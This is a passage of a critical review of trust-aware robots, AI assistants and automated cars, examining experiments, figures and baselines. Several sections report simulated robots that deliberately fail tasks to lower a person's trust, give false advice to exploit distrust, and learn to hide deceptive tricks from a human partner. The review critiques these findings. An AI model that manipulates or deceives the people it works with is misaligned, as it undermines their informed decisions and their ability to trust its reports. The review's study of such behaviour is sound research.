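Another part predicts whether the person will step in. It converts trust into a belief *b* that the robot will succeed with the object, and works out how many points the person expects from letting it try. For the glass, this is 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*). A logistic function turns the expected points into a probability:

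probability of letting the robot continue = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−expected points))

A person who thinks the robot has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding with the glass lets it continue 86 per cent of the time, but only 5 per cent of the time if they think the chance is 50 per cent. Oddly, under the formula, someone who is certain that the robot will succeed still takes over the bottle 27 per cent of the time but the glass only 5 per cent, because the bottle is worth fewer points.

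The robot keeps a probability for each of the seven trust levels and revises them when the person acts. Suppose levels 2 and 6 are equally likely, and the person would leave the glass to the robot 10 per cent of the time at level 2 and 80 per cent of the time at level 6. The probability of level 6 then rises to 89 per cent if the person lets the robot continue and falls to 18 per cent if the person steps in. The robot learns much less when it reaches for a bottle, because trust has little effect on whether people step in.

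An algorithm then computes the best action for every combination of remaining objects and beliefs about trust. It accounts for the points an action can earn, what the action can reveal about trust and how it can change trust. If people would take over the glass 60 per cent of the time at the start and 20 per cent of the time after four successes, reaching for it first earns 1.2 points on average and reaching for it last earns 2.4. The discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces the later reward by only about 4 per cent, so the robot begins with the bottles. Each extra object quadruples the number of states, so the computation grows quickly, and Chen and colleagues estimate that their algorithm could handle about nine objects.

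They fitted the model to 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose whether to step in and rated their trust after each object. Including trust improved the predictions only slightly. The log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when a model makes the observed choices more probable, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 for a model in which beliefs about the robot never change. But the trust model has at least three more free parameters. Akaike's criterion, a common correction for extra parameters, subtracts one from the log-likelihood for each, which would cancel almost all of the gain.

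*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) later applied the same structure to a robot that encounters incidents during its task and a person who may take over.

### What the table-clearing experiments compared

Chen and colleagues tested the plan on 201 new people online. About half worked with the trust-aware robot and half with a "myopic" one that ignored trust. The trust-aware robot estimated trust from its model, without access to the questionnaires. Its teams scored an average of 0.4 standard deviations higher (*d* = 0.4, p = 0.006), and people stepped in 54 per cent less often on the can and 31 per cent less often on the glass.

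Another 20 people worked with a real robot arm, ten under each policy. Nobody took the can from the trust-aware robot, and people intervened 71 per cent less often when it went to move the glass. The scores differed by 1.5 standard deviations (p = 0.004), but with such small groups the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 2.5.

The robot never failed in either experiment, so every intervention lost points and more reliance was always better. The results therefore show that a robot can overcome unwarranted distrust, but they cannot show that it can keep trust at the right level.

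The comparison also favoured the trust-aware robot. The myopic robot assumed that people's behaviour would never change, so the order of the objects affected its expected total reward only through the discount of 1 per cent per step. The discount led it to take the glass first, then the can and then the bottles, which is the worst order if people need time to gain trust. In Chen and colleagues' example run, the trust-aware robot took the objects in the reverse order. A robot that always used that order might have scored just as well without estimating trust. Chen and colleagues did not test one, so their experiments cannot separate the benefit of tracking trust from the benefit of starting with the low-risk objects.

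Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, even though their behaviour did. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than late ones, so the myopic robot gained a lot of trust whenever someone let it move the glass or the can at the start. The trust-aware robot did better because it reached for the glass once trust had grown. When Chen and colleagues added this effect of early successes to the model, the new plan moved the can second instead of fourth, but they did not test it with people.

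### Failing on purpose

If the robot is bad at handling the glass, more trust can do harm. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90 per cent of the time. Leaving the glass to this robot loses 7.8 points on average, while stepping in loses none. The robot's best plan is to reach for the glass first, while trust is still low and the person is likely to take over.

Chen and colleagues then allowed the robot to fail on purpose, and they cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under the new plan, the robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust is already low, and the robot soon goes for the glass. If the person lets it take the can, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles to reduce trust, and reaches for the glass last.

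An agent that fails with all three bottles gives up 0.9 points of reward. Ignoring the discount, this is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take over the glass. With the original bottle reward, the increase would have to be at least 38 percentage points, so the strategy depends on the bottles being worth little.

A robot that maximises trust instead reaches for the glass first. The person will probably step in before seeing it fail, and if it does fail, trust has less room to drop than it would later. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the robot that maximised points averaged −1.36 and the one that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The published version of the paper gives −1.33 and −1.67, with an effect size of only 0.1. Maximising trust was therefore slightly worse in this simulation. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of deliberate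 failure, because it leaves out a robot that maximises points without failing on purpose.

### The manipulation objection

A robot that drops bottles it could have carried gives the person false evidence to change what they do. This looks like manipulation, even if it protects the glass. The robot does share the person's goal, and the person is right not to trust it with the glass, but they also come to believe, wrongly, that it can't handle bottles. The model cannot represent this mistake because it has only one trust level for the whole robot.

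The model also leaves out what happens if people discover the deception. Chen and colleagues assume that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, so nobody in the simulation becomes suspicious when the bottles start to fall. The plan ends with the fifth object, so distrust that lasts beyond the task has no consequences for the robot.

A robot's incentive to deceive depends on what it expects a distrustful person to do. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. They used the Beta model to represent human trust. With their weights for time and injury, the penalty for searching a safe site is 6 points without the gear and 50 with it.

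Suppose the robot is sure a site is safe, but the person's trust is only 0.3. Some people may do the opposite of what an adviser they distrust recommends. If this person follows the advice with probability 0.3 and otherwise does the opposite, honest advice loses 36.8 points on average, while telling them to wear the gear loses only 19.2. The false advice also lowers trust further, which makes the person's contrary response more predictable. If the person instead ignores distrusted advice and decides alone, lying has no such advantage, because it changes what they do only when they follow the advice.

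Guo and colleagues tried to correct the deception by adding a reward for accurate advice, which started high and shrank over the mission. The table shows the average cost of a mission when the robot detects threats accurately and trust starts at 0.33.

| Robot's plan | Cost if people do the opposite | Cost if people decide alone | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the opposite, no trust reward | 768 | 809 | 0.22 |
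| Expects the opposite, with trust reward | 833 | 763 | 0.35 |
| Expects people to decide alone, no trust reward | 878 | 711 | 0.48 |

Manipulation gave the best result when the robot's assumption about people was right and the worst when it was wrong. The trust reward made the robot more honest, but worsened its result by 65 points if people really did the opposite of what it recommended. When trust started at 0.67, the reward worsened the result very little. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes use reverse psychology on each other, but a simulation can't show how often they would respond to a robot this way.

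A robot can exploit what people assume about it without misleading them. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, note that people often infer a robot's goal by assuming that the robot is acting in the best way to reach it. A robot that knows this can use its actions to communicate. In their user study, this behaviour influenced people and increased their involvement in the task.

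### Rewarding a robot for being trusted

A trust reward can distract a robot from its task if the robot can collect it indefinitely. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, therefore used a bonus of the form

bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is a number that grows with the robot's record of successes. In the sum of the discounted bonuses, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total depends only on the first and last states. A designer can therefore scale Φ so that the robot never gives up more than a chosen number of expected task points.

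Guo and colleagues simulated the search mission with different limits. With no bonus, the robot reversed its advice once trust fell below about one half. With a limit of 30 points, it stayed honest at somewhat lower trust. With a limit of 300, nearly seven times the points lost by wearing the gear needlessly at one site, it was honest in most situations. The proof therefore limits how many points the robot loses but not how often it deceives people, because the robot will still lie if the lie earns more than the bonus for honesty.

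A badly chosen trust reward may also teach a robot to hide its deception. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a card game in which an opponent plays cards face down and may lie about them. The robot knows whether the opponent is lying and advises its simulated human partner whether to challenge. The partner tends to do the opposite of what the robot advises when trust is low, and trust changes only after a challenge, when the cards are turned over.

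If the opponent is lying and the robot advises against a challenge, a distrustful partner challenges anyway and sees from the cards that the advice was bad. If the opponent is honest and the robot recommends a challenge, a distrustful partner does nothing, so the cards stay face down. Yu and colleagues counted how often the robot successfully used each trick. Accuracy in the table is the share of decisions in which the partner judged the opponent correctly.

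| What the robot's reward includes | Accuracy | Tricks likely to be exposed | Tricks likely to go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team result | 0.74 | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team result and trust | 0.68 | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team result, plus trust only when trust is low (ToP-ToM) | 0.63 | 192 | 1,468 |

ToP-ToM reduced the total number of tricks by more than half but more than tripled the number that would go unnoticed. Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and performance, though someone who objects to manipulation would see it as better concealment. Accuracy also suffered, since random advice achieved 0.61. When trust was low, ToP-ToM's accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.53 for random advice.

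### Asking for help

A robot that expects to drop a glass can ask the person to take it. At the table, this would prevent the same breakage as failing on purpose, without losing the points for the bottles. Chen and colleagues' robot arm could not speak, and they doubt that telling people is always enough. They note that drivers may ignore Tesla's instruction to keep their hands on the wheel because the autopilot has worked well for thousands of miles. A request at the moment of handover is harder to ignore than a general warning because nothing happens until the person responds.

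Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied such requests with a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves. The robot succeeded in 97 per cent of easy attempts and 75 per cent of hard ones, where obstacles blocked the direct path. It earned 3 points for a success, lost 4 for a failure and earned nothing if the supervisor interrupted. If it asked for help, the supervisor collected the object by remote control and the team earned 1 point.

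They first used data from 33 people to fit a model with two hidden levels of trust, high and low. On hard attempts, people let the robot continue 94 per cent of the time when trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. Under the resulting plan, the robot never asks for help on easy objects. On hard ones, it asks unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73.

A simple calculation gives the same threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object earns 1.25 points on average and asking earns 1, so an attempt is better if the person will let the robot continue more than 80 per cent of the time. With the estimated rates, that requires a probability of high trust above about 0.73. The robot therefore benefits from tracking trust, but planning ahead seems to add almost nothing here.

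In a second experiment, 18 people worked with both the trust-aware robot, which had a median score of 84, and one that ignored trust, which had a median of 69 (p = 0.0007). The robot that ignored trust never asked for help, because Mangalindan and colleagues estimated that attempting a hard object would earn it 1.02 points on average, barely more than the 1 point for asking. They did not test a robot that always asked for help with hard objects. By their estimates, never asking and always asking for help with hard objects should both average about 76 points over the 40 attempts, and even a robot that nobody interrupted should average only about 81. The 15-point gap between the medians is therefore larger than these estimates imply. Each failure in place of a success lowers the score by 7 points, so with 18 people, chance may explain part of the gap.

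The scoring also favours asking. The supervisor does the same work after a request as after an interruption, but only the request earns a point. If a request earned nothing, the robot would do better by always trying. The extra point is reasonable if a planned handover is safer or less stressful than a sudden one, but the experiment assumes this benefit without measuring it.

Trust ratings averaged 50.7 after people worked with the trust-aware robot and 44.9 after they worked with the other one (p = 0.03). The evidence that the requests themselves increased trust is weaker. In the model, a request on a hard object turns low trust into high trust with a probability of 0.13 (standard error 0.17). A success on a hard object does so with a probability of 0.64, while a success on an easy one has no effect. This raises doubt about building trust with bottles. Easy successes may raise the trust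 of someone new to the robot without repairing trust that the robot has lost.

### Adapting advice to the user's trust

An AI assistant can respond to a user's trust by changing what it explains. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, gave people 30 problems each. Participants chose an answer, saw the assistant's answer and confidence, and then made a final decision. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant so that the researchers could control its accuracy.

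Doctors who initially disagreed with the assistant accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. The confidence figures they saw matched the assistant's real accuracy, but their reliance on it still varied with their trust. Trust may not have caused the difference, because people who know less about a problem may both trust the assistant more and defer to it more.

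Srinivasan and Thomason then tested two kinds of explanation. The assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They compared each adaptive version with an assistant that never explained and one that always gave the same type of explanation. Each version had 30 users for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses.

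| Moment | Adaptive response | Change in the targeted error | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Reasons for the answer | Wrongly rejected advice down 13–31% | Up 10–19% |
| High trust | Reasons against the answer | Wrongly accepted advice down 10–23% | Up 8–20% |

The ranges cover the different tasks and assistants, with no explanations as the baseline. They apply only to problems where the user initially disagreed with the assistant and had low or high trust. The gains were generally smaller across all disagreements.

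The assistant that always explained itself is a more useful comparison than the myopic robot at the table, because it gave the same help at a fixed rate. It did worse than the adaptive version, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations encounter many misleading ones and stop believing them. If so, explaining less often might help regardless of how much the user trusts the assistant. The study did not test this by including an assistant that gave as many explanations as the adaptive one at random moments.

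The groups also became harder to compare as the experiment went on. People were randomly assigned an assistant, but the explanations could change their later trust, and therefore who was in the low-trust group. Users also had to wait 15 seconds before responding to a supporting explanation, so some of the benefit may have come from the delay. However, a separate test suggests that delays do not always help. A ten-second pause after the advice reduced errors when trust was high. When trust was low, the assistant displayed a "thinking" message for ten seconds without doing any extra reasoning, which had little effect.

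Giving reasons against an answer is more open than failing on purpose, because the user can examine the reasons. But an assistant that chooses which side of the argument to show still steers the user. Srinivasan and Thomason reject using the method to misrepresent what the AI believes, and recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. Their rule also responds to high trust even when that trust is justified. Caution was often useful with a simulated assistant that was right 64 to 71 per cent of the time, but raising doubts about a much more accurate assistant could lead people to reject good advice.

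Another test of the method used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions, with 30 people in each group. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy was 67.8 per cent with adaptive explanations and 58.4 per cent without them. Wrongly rejected advice fell from 65.1 to 44.4 per cent when trust was low, and wrongly accepted advice fell from 56.4 to 42.4 per cent when it was high. This test had no version that always explained its answers.

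All these assistants relied on users to report their trust after every problem. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated trust from behaviour alone, and their estimates tended to rise with people's own ratings but varied widely in the middle of the scale. Srinivasan and Thomason tested five methods of estimating trust on 30 people whose data they had not used to fit the methods. A running average of the assistant's successes and failures had a correlation of 0.43 with reported trust, and the best method reached 0.51. No method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting moments of low or high trust. This score penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for perfect detection. An assistant that relied on these estimates would therefore often give the wrong kind of explanation.

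## Evidence from simulated highway merging

A car joining a motorway has no trust rating from the driver beside it, and the two may be near each other for only a few seconds. Pan and colleagues test dynamic trust under these conditions in a simulation called Trust-MARL. They report fewer collisions, shorter journeys and smoother driving than with three rival methods. But their main figures come from light traffic with no human drivers, and the table meant to isolate the effect of trust contradicts the conclusion they draw from it.

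### The road and the training

Pan and colleagues simulated a 10-kilometre, two-lane road with a ramp in the traffic simulator SUMO. They varied the share of automated cars (0, 30, 70 or 100 per cent) and the demand (300, 600 or 900 vehicles an hour). Four fifths of the vehicles started on the main road and one fifth on the ramp. They ran each of the 12 combinations with ten random seeds, and each run had an hour of warm-up followed by five hours of measurement. At the highest demand, about 9,000 vehicles joined from the ramp in each combination.

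The cars trained in stages, first in light, fully automated traffic, then with some human drivers, then in denser traffic, and finally in random mixes of traffic density and share of automated cars. The learning method, MASAC, encourages agents to keep trying varied actions. Training covered the same demand levels and the same kind of simulated driver as the tests, so the results show how well the cars handle familiar conditions, not how they would cope with a new kind of driver.

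### How the simulated people drive

Two standard formulas control the human drivers. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a driver's acceleration from their speed and the gap to the car in front:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (speed ÷ desired speed)⁴ − (desired gap ÷ actual gap)²]

desired gap = minimum gap + speed × *T* + speed × closing speed ÷ (2√(*ab*))

Here *a* is the driver's maximum acceleration (1 m/s²), *b* is a comfortable braking rate (1.5 m/s²) and *T* is the time gap the driver prefers to keep from the car ahead (1.2 seconds). The minimum gap is 2 metres and the desired speed is 30 m/s. At 25 m/s behind a car at the same speed, the driver wants a gap of 32 metres. If the actual gap is 50 metres, the driver accelerates at 0.1 m/s². If the gap is still 50 metres but the car ahead is 5 m/s slower, the desired gap grows to 83 metres and the driver brakes at 2.2 m/s².

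The second formula, MOBIL, decides when to change lanes. The driver first checks that the new follower, the car that would end up behind them, would not have to brake harder than 4 m/s². They then change lanes if

own gain + 0.2 × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > 0.3

Each gain is a change in acceleration, in m/s². If the driver gains 0.8, the new follower loses 2 and the old follower gains 0.5, the total is 0.5 and the driver changes lanes. If the new follower loses 3.5 instead, the total is only 0.2 and the driver stays in the current lane.

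The 0.2 is the politeness factor, which works like a fixed cooperation weight. The drivers' traits vary somewhat at random, but their actions depend mostly on the gaps and speeds around them. A record of a driver's earlier behavior therefore helps little in predicting what that driver will do next, so this simulation is a poor test of whether keeping such a record is worthwhile.

### Collisions, delays and recovery

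At 900 vehicles an hour with every car automated, the average travel time was 700 seconds with Trust-MARL, compared with 780 seconds for a baseline that follows fixed merging rules. Trust-MARL also made the ride smoother, reducing jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from 1.5 to 0.8 m/s³. The table shows the collision rates in the same conditions and the results of a separate test of recovery.

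| Method | Collision rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed merging rules | 5.2% | More than 1,000 s |
| Learning without cooperation | 4% | 820 s |
| Trust and game theory without learning | About 3.2% | 610 s |
| Trust-MARL | 2.5% | 410 s |

The improvements in collisions, travel time and jerk all come from traffic with no human drivers. Every car runs the same controller, so the trust is between identical controllers. Pan and colleagues write that collisions fall below 3 per cent once automated cars make up more than 70 per cent of traffic, but the only share above 70 per cent that they tested was 100 per cent.

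"Collision" probably doesn't mean a crash. Pan and colleagues also call these events conflicts, and their sensors recorded how close vehicles came to hitting each other. With human drivers only, the rate at the highest demand was 10.5 per cent of merges, which would mean about 19 crashes an hour at a single ramp. If the figures count near misses, they are still useful for comparing methods, but not for forecasting accidents. The gap between 3.2 and 2.5 per cent, about 60 events in 9,000 merges, is unlikely to be due to chance unless the events came in clusters because one bad merge set off several others.

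The recovery test does include human drivers. Pan and colleagues suddenly reduced the share of automated cars, for example from 70 to 30 per cent, and measured how long traffic on the main road took to return to 90 per cent of its earlier flow. Trust-MARL needed a third less time than the next best method. That method also uses trust, according to Pan and colleagues, but doesn't learn, so the faster recovery may be due to learning rather than trust. The test also changes the mix of drivers but not the character of each one. A car starts with a trust level of 0.5 towards any vehicle it hasn't met, whether or not the traffic has just changed.

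In another simulation, demand rose to a peak of 1,000 vehicles an hour on the main road and 250 on the ramp. For the first 90 minutes, Trust-MARL moved 10 to 15 per cent more vehicles an hour through the bottleneck than the next best controller, and the drop in capacity that followed came about 15 minutes later. On the main road, however, flow under Trust-MARL collapsed towards zero about 15 minutes earlier than under the other methods. Pan and colleagues suggest that cooperation uses up the space between cars sooner, which would be a drawback of cooperating that the averages don't show.

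### How heavy the traffic was

Pan and colleagues call 900 vehicles an hour high density, which is 450 per lane on the two-lane road. University of Idaho course material puts the capacity of an ideal freeway at 2,400 cars per lane per hour. The simulated road falls short of that ideal, which assumes at least ten lanes in a city, but its capacity would have to be less than a fifth of that figure for this traffic to fill it. The IDM, the formula that controls the simulated human drivers, also implies that the road is far from full. With the published settings and cars 5 metres long, each lane can carry about 2,100 vehicles an hour in steady traffic.

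Engineers also grade freeways by density, from A (freest) to F (breakdown). In the Texas transport department's guidance, *9.3.4.2 Freeways* gives an A to a basic freeway section with no more than 11 cars per mile in each lane. At 30 m/s, 450 cars an hour is fewer than 7 per mile. Cars in the same lane would be 240 metres apart on average, and an automated car would have fewer than two other vehicles within the 100 metres over which it exchanges data. Even if the figure of 900 vehicles were per lane, the road would get a B.

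The travel times are hard to reconcile with this. A car driving at the desired speed covers 10 kilometres in 333 seconds. Under Trust-MARL the trip took 700 seconds, an average of 14 m/s, on a road with room for several times as much traffic. Either something other than the number of cars slowed them down, such as cars stopping at the end of the ramp, or the demand figures are wrong. In either case, Trust-MARL may have saved its 80 seconds by reducing a problem that a competent simple controller wouldn't have had. The fixed rule is a weak baseline, since it produced conflicts in 5 per cent of merges even in such light traffic.

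### The ablation

In an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, Pan and colleagues compared four versions of their controller at high demand. They label all three columns of figures as percentage reductions from the rule-based baseline.

| Version | Collision rate | Travel time | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory only | 2.1 | 6.8 | 13.2 |
| Learning only | 1.7 | 5.4 | 11.0 |
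| Learning and game theory | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| Learning, game theory and trust | 1.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |

If the labels are right, adding trust makes the system worse. It makes the reduction in collisions a fifth smaller, and shrinks the reductions in travel time and jerk by slightly more than a fifth. Learning would also be harmful, because game theory alone does best on every measure. Pan and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the full system "yields the strongest gains in safety, efficiency, and comfort".

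In the text, Pan and colleagues treat the collision column as a resulting rate and the other two as reductions. They write that the full system cuts collisions *to* 1.2 per cent, but travel time *by* 3.8 per cent and jerk *by* 7.4 per cent. On this reading, adding trust lowers collisions from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent but makes journeys longer and rougher. That is plausible for a mechanism that makes cars more cautious, but Pan and colleagues don't claim this either.

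The paper's conclusion follows only if smaller numbers are better in all three columns. Trust would then improve every measure by 20 to 24 per cent compared with learning and game theory alone. The order of the versions and the commentary on their weaknesses fit this reading. But then the column labels and the sentence about travel time and jerk would be wrong, and it is unclear what a travel time of 3.8 per cent would mean.

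None of the readings fits the main results well. With full automation at 900 vehicles an hour, the full system reduced collisions by 52 per cent, travel time by 10 per cent and jerk by 47 per cent relative to the same baseline. Reductions of 1.2, 3.8 and 7.4 per cent would require very different conditions, perhaps a much smaller automated share. If 1.2 per cent is a collision rate, it is less than half the 2.5 per cent in the main results, even though collisions there were rarest when every car was automated. Game theory alone, at 2.1 per cent, would also have a lower collision rate than the full system had in the main results.

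The mistake may be only a labelling error, and Pan and colleagues probably meant the third reading. But this is the study's only direct comparison of the finished controller with and without trust, and a reader has to assume the conclusion to interpret the numbers. *Trust-Based Multi-Agent Framework for On-Ramp Merging Integrating Large Language Models*, a related project, shares much of its wording with the Trust-MARL abstract and adds a language model that coordinates cars across a region. Its abstract reports significant improvements but gives no figures, so it does not help resolve the ambiguity.

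### What the controller was never compared with

Even a clean ablation would lack a static baseline, such as the same controller with trust in every neighbour fixed at 0.7, which gives others' interests half the weight. Pan and colleagues' account suggests that this baseline would be a strong competitor. They explain that without trust, the cars commit too much to cooperation and then brake harshly when a partner doesn't cooperate. Trust that falls after an unhelpful act would correct this excessive cooperation, but so might a lower fixed cooperation weight or a rule that copies the neighbour's last act.

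The training curves come closer to a controlled test, because Trust-MARL is MASAC plus a trust module and plain MASAC was one of the baselines. Over ten runs, Trust-MARL learned faster, ended with higher rewards and varied less. But trust also changes how the reward weighs a car's own interests against its neighbours'. Unless Pan and colleagues scored both systems with the same fixed weights, the higher rewards may reflect different weighting rather than better driving.

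### A baseline built to stop attackers

For the method with trust but no learning, Pan and colleagues cite *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2023), which they describe as using game theory to guide human-like interactions during merging. But Ahmad and colleagues study a junction without traffic lights where every vehicle is automated, and they use no game theory.

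They are concerned with security, because a vehicle that has been hacked or does not cooperate might try to cause a collision or a traffic jam. The system builds a trust score for each vehicle from accumulated evidence about its behaviour and compares the score with thresholds. It can also change the order in which vehicles cross, which limits how much one bad vehicle can delay the rest. Trust-MARL uses trust for a different purpose, to set how generous a car should be to ordinary neighbours.

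Pan and colleagues must have changed this system a good deal to use it on a ramp with human drivers, but their description of the baseline doesn't explain how. The 3.2 per cent collision rate is therefore weak evidence about the controller that Ahmad and colleagues designed. Trust-MARL's better score also doesn't show that it is safer against an attacker, because Pan and colleagues leave deceptive vehicles that exploit the trust mechanism to future work.

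In *Safe and Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues extended the approach with control barrier functions, mathematical limits that keep a vehicle's motion within a safe range. These limits are a good place to apply trust, because a designer can require a wider margin around a distrusted vehicle while keeping a basic margin around a trusted one. Trust-MARL's reward does not guarantee this minimum, because high trust reduces the weight on the car's own safe following distance.

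### Live drivers

A month after Trust-MARL, several of the same researchers tested human drivers in a simulator. In *TGLD*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 drivers, half of them aggressive and half defensive according to a questionnaire. Each drove on the main road, surrounded by a 360-degree screen, and chose whether to yield when an automated car signalled to join from a ramp. After the merge, the driver pulled over and filled in a questionnaire about trust in automation. The researchers classed 21 drivers as having high trust and 15 as having low trust.

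In the *TGLD* system, the car estimates how much the driver trusts *it*, the reverse of the direction in Trust-MARL. A neural network predicts the driver's movements many times, with random variation, and labels each predicted path as moving ahead, falling back or uncertain. The trust level is the share of paths that are not uncertain. If a driver is determined to close the gap, and 95 of 100 predicted paths move ahead while 5 are uncertain, the trust level is 0.95. A hesitant driver who would probably yield, with 60 paths falling back and 40 uncertain, gets 0.60.

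This number measures how predictable the driver is, so a driver who distrusts automated cars and always blocks them would count as highly trusting. Predictability is still useful to a merging car, perhaps more useful than trust. The number also sets how much weight the driver's interests get in the group's total payoff, so in the example the blocker's interests count for more than the hesitant yielder's. Pan and colleagues don't report how closely the number matched the questionnaires.

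Among defensive drivers, the smallest time gap between the two cars during the merge had a median of 2.44 seconds when trust was high and fell as low as 0.84 seconds when trust was low. Aggressive drivers with low trust made the automated car slow down markedly. The researchers conclude that low trust makes the car more defensive. But people filled in the trust questionnaire after the merge, so a tense merge may have lowered their trust instead.

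*TGLD* also compares merging with and without the trust mechanism, and its results are easier to interpret than those of the Trust-MARL ablation. In this test, trust made merging faster and smoother, with average speeds of 13 to 15 m/s, against 11 to 13 m/s without it (p < 0.001), and a lower maximum jerk (p = 0.002). There was no detectable change in safety, as the smallest time gap did not differ significantly (p = 0.157) and neither version had a collision.

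It is unclear whether live drivers took part in both halves of the comparison. The 21 high-trust and 15 low-trust cases add up to one drive per person, but a paired test needs two, and the researchers say only that they tested both versions in identical merging simulations. If they replayed or simulated the human driver, that driver could not have reacted to the car's different behaviour. The system also rewards the car for being predictable and for making a good response easy for the other driver, and neither reward needs an estimate of trust. If the baseline lacked these rewards as well as the trust estimate, the rewards alone could account for the improvement. *TGLD* doesn't include a version with every driver's trust fixed at the starting value of 0.5, which would have helped to separate these effects.

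The idea that predictable behaviour earns trust is older than *TGLD*. In *Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers*, Ozkan and Ma (2022) modelled the trust of the person driving behind an automated car as how much sense the car's plan makes to that person. They included this "explicability" among the car's control objectives, and modelled trust was higher than for a car controlled without it. This result is almost guaranteed, since the car was optimising the quantity that defined trust. A study with people would be needed to show whether drivers behind such a car trust it more.

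### Recorded drivers

Recordings of real traffic can show how often trust might matter. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) analyses 7,636 lane changes in data from Waymo, the robotaxi company. A clustering algorithm classed the vehicles as cooperative or uncooperative. Automated vehicles were cooperative more often than human drivers, both when they changed lanes and when another vehicle did.

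The analysis then estimated how much each vehicle could gain. Only about 4 per cent of events were social dilemmas for the vehicle changing lanes, and about 11 per cent for the other vehicle. In the rest, a vehicle's own interest didn't conflict with the joint interest in this way, so a car would gain little from adjusting its generosity to each driver. Merges from a ramp may produce more conflicts, because one driver runs out of road.

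Most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas or Stag Hunts. In a Stag Hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who defects. If mutual cooperation is worth 4 points, defecting is worth 3 whatever the other player does, and cooperating alone is worth 0, a selfish player should cooperate when the other is more than 75 per cent likely to cooperate. A forecast of the partner's next move can therefore give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate, which it cannot do in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, so the Stag Hunt is the more promising case for a trust level in traffic.

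The study also simulated repeated encounters of this kind, and cooperation increased at every share of automated vehicles. The simulation used evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common, so cooperation can spread without any driver remembering another. The recorded vehicles were not running a trust controller, so their data cannot show whether one would have helped.

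A more realistic simulation would need human drivers whose behaviour depends on their experience with automated cars. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes drivers who follow an automated car closely after seeing it drive smoothly but leave an excessive gap after it stops abruptly. It still lists adding such trust dynamics to simulated drivers as a promising direction for research. The IDM could represent a simple version by letting *T* change with experience. At 25 m/s, a driver whose *T* rose from 1.2 to 2 seconds after an abrupt stop would want a gap of 52 metres instead of 32, so an automated car that braked defensively out of distrust would waste road space.

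## Evidence from games and networks of artificial agents

Researchers can isolate causes more easily in games and small networks than in traffic. They can make one partner fail at set times, replay the same encounter thousands of times, and remove one part of an agent without changing the rest. Several studies report that trust helps software agents share food, agree on a value, play repeated games or escape from a room. Few of them include the comparisons needed to show that trust caused the improvement.

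### Sharing food in a tower

Chen and colleagues tested Emergent Trust Learning in their tower, where four agents share four units of food. An agent earns a point for each unit it eats and loses a point if its hunger has reached the starvation level. The comparison agents used two simple methods, Q-learning and Monte Carlo control. Monte Carlo control values an action by the average total reward that followed it. The success rate, which reflects survival, stayed above 90 per cent with Emergent Trust Learning but fluctuated or stagnated for the comparison agents.

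The simple methods' failure is not surprising. Agents average one unit each whether everyone takes two, which leaves the lower two agents with nothing, or everyone takes one. The only gain from taking one is that nobody starves. Because the agents keep changing floors at random, a greedy agent is no more likely than a restrained one to end up at the bottom. Restraint benefits an agent only if it makes the others more restrained later, and these methods have no good way to learn this.

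The success of the agents with trust is harder to explain, because their success rate was high from the first episodes and hardly changed. If they had learned restraint during the test, the rate should have climbed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents converged quickly from a favourable starting point. The starting settings may therefore explain most of their success.

A second test gives better evidence of learning. Chen and colleagues forced every agent to take two units for the first 200 episodes, which kept the success rate near zero. Once the agents could choose, the rate climbed back above 90 per cent after about 3,000 episodes. This slow climb strengthens the doubt about the main test, where restraint appeared at once, although memories from the forced episodes may have slowed the agents down. They report no recovery test for the simple methods or for their own method without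 trust. Emergent Trust Learning also adds short-term and long-term memory and a variable exploration rate, and either might explain the recovery.

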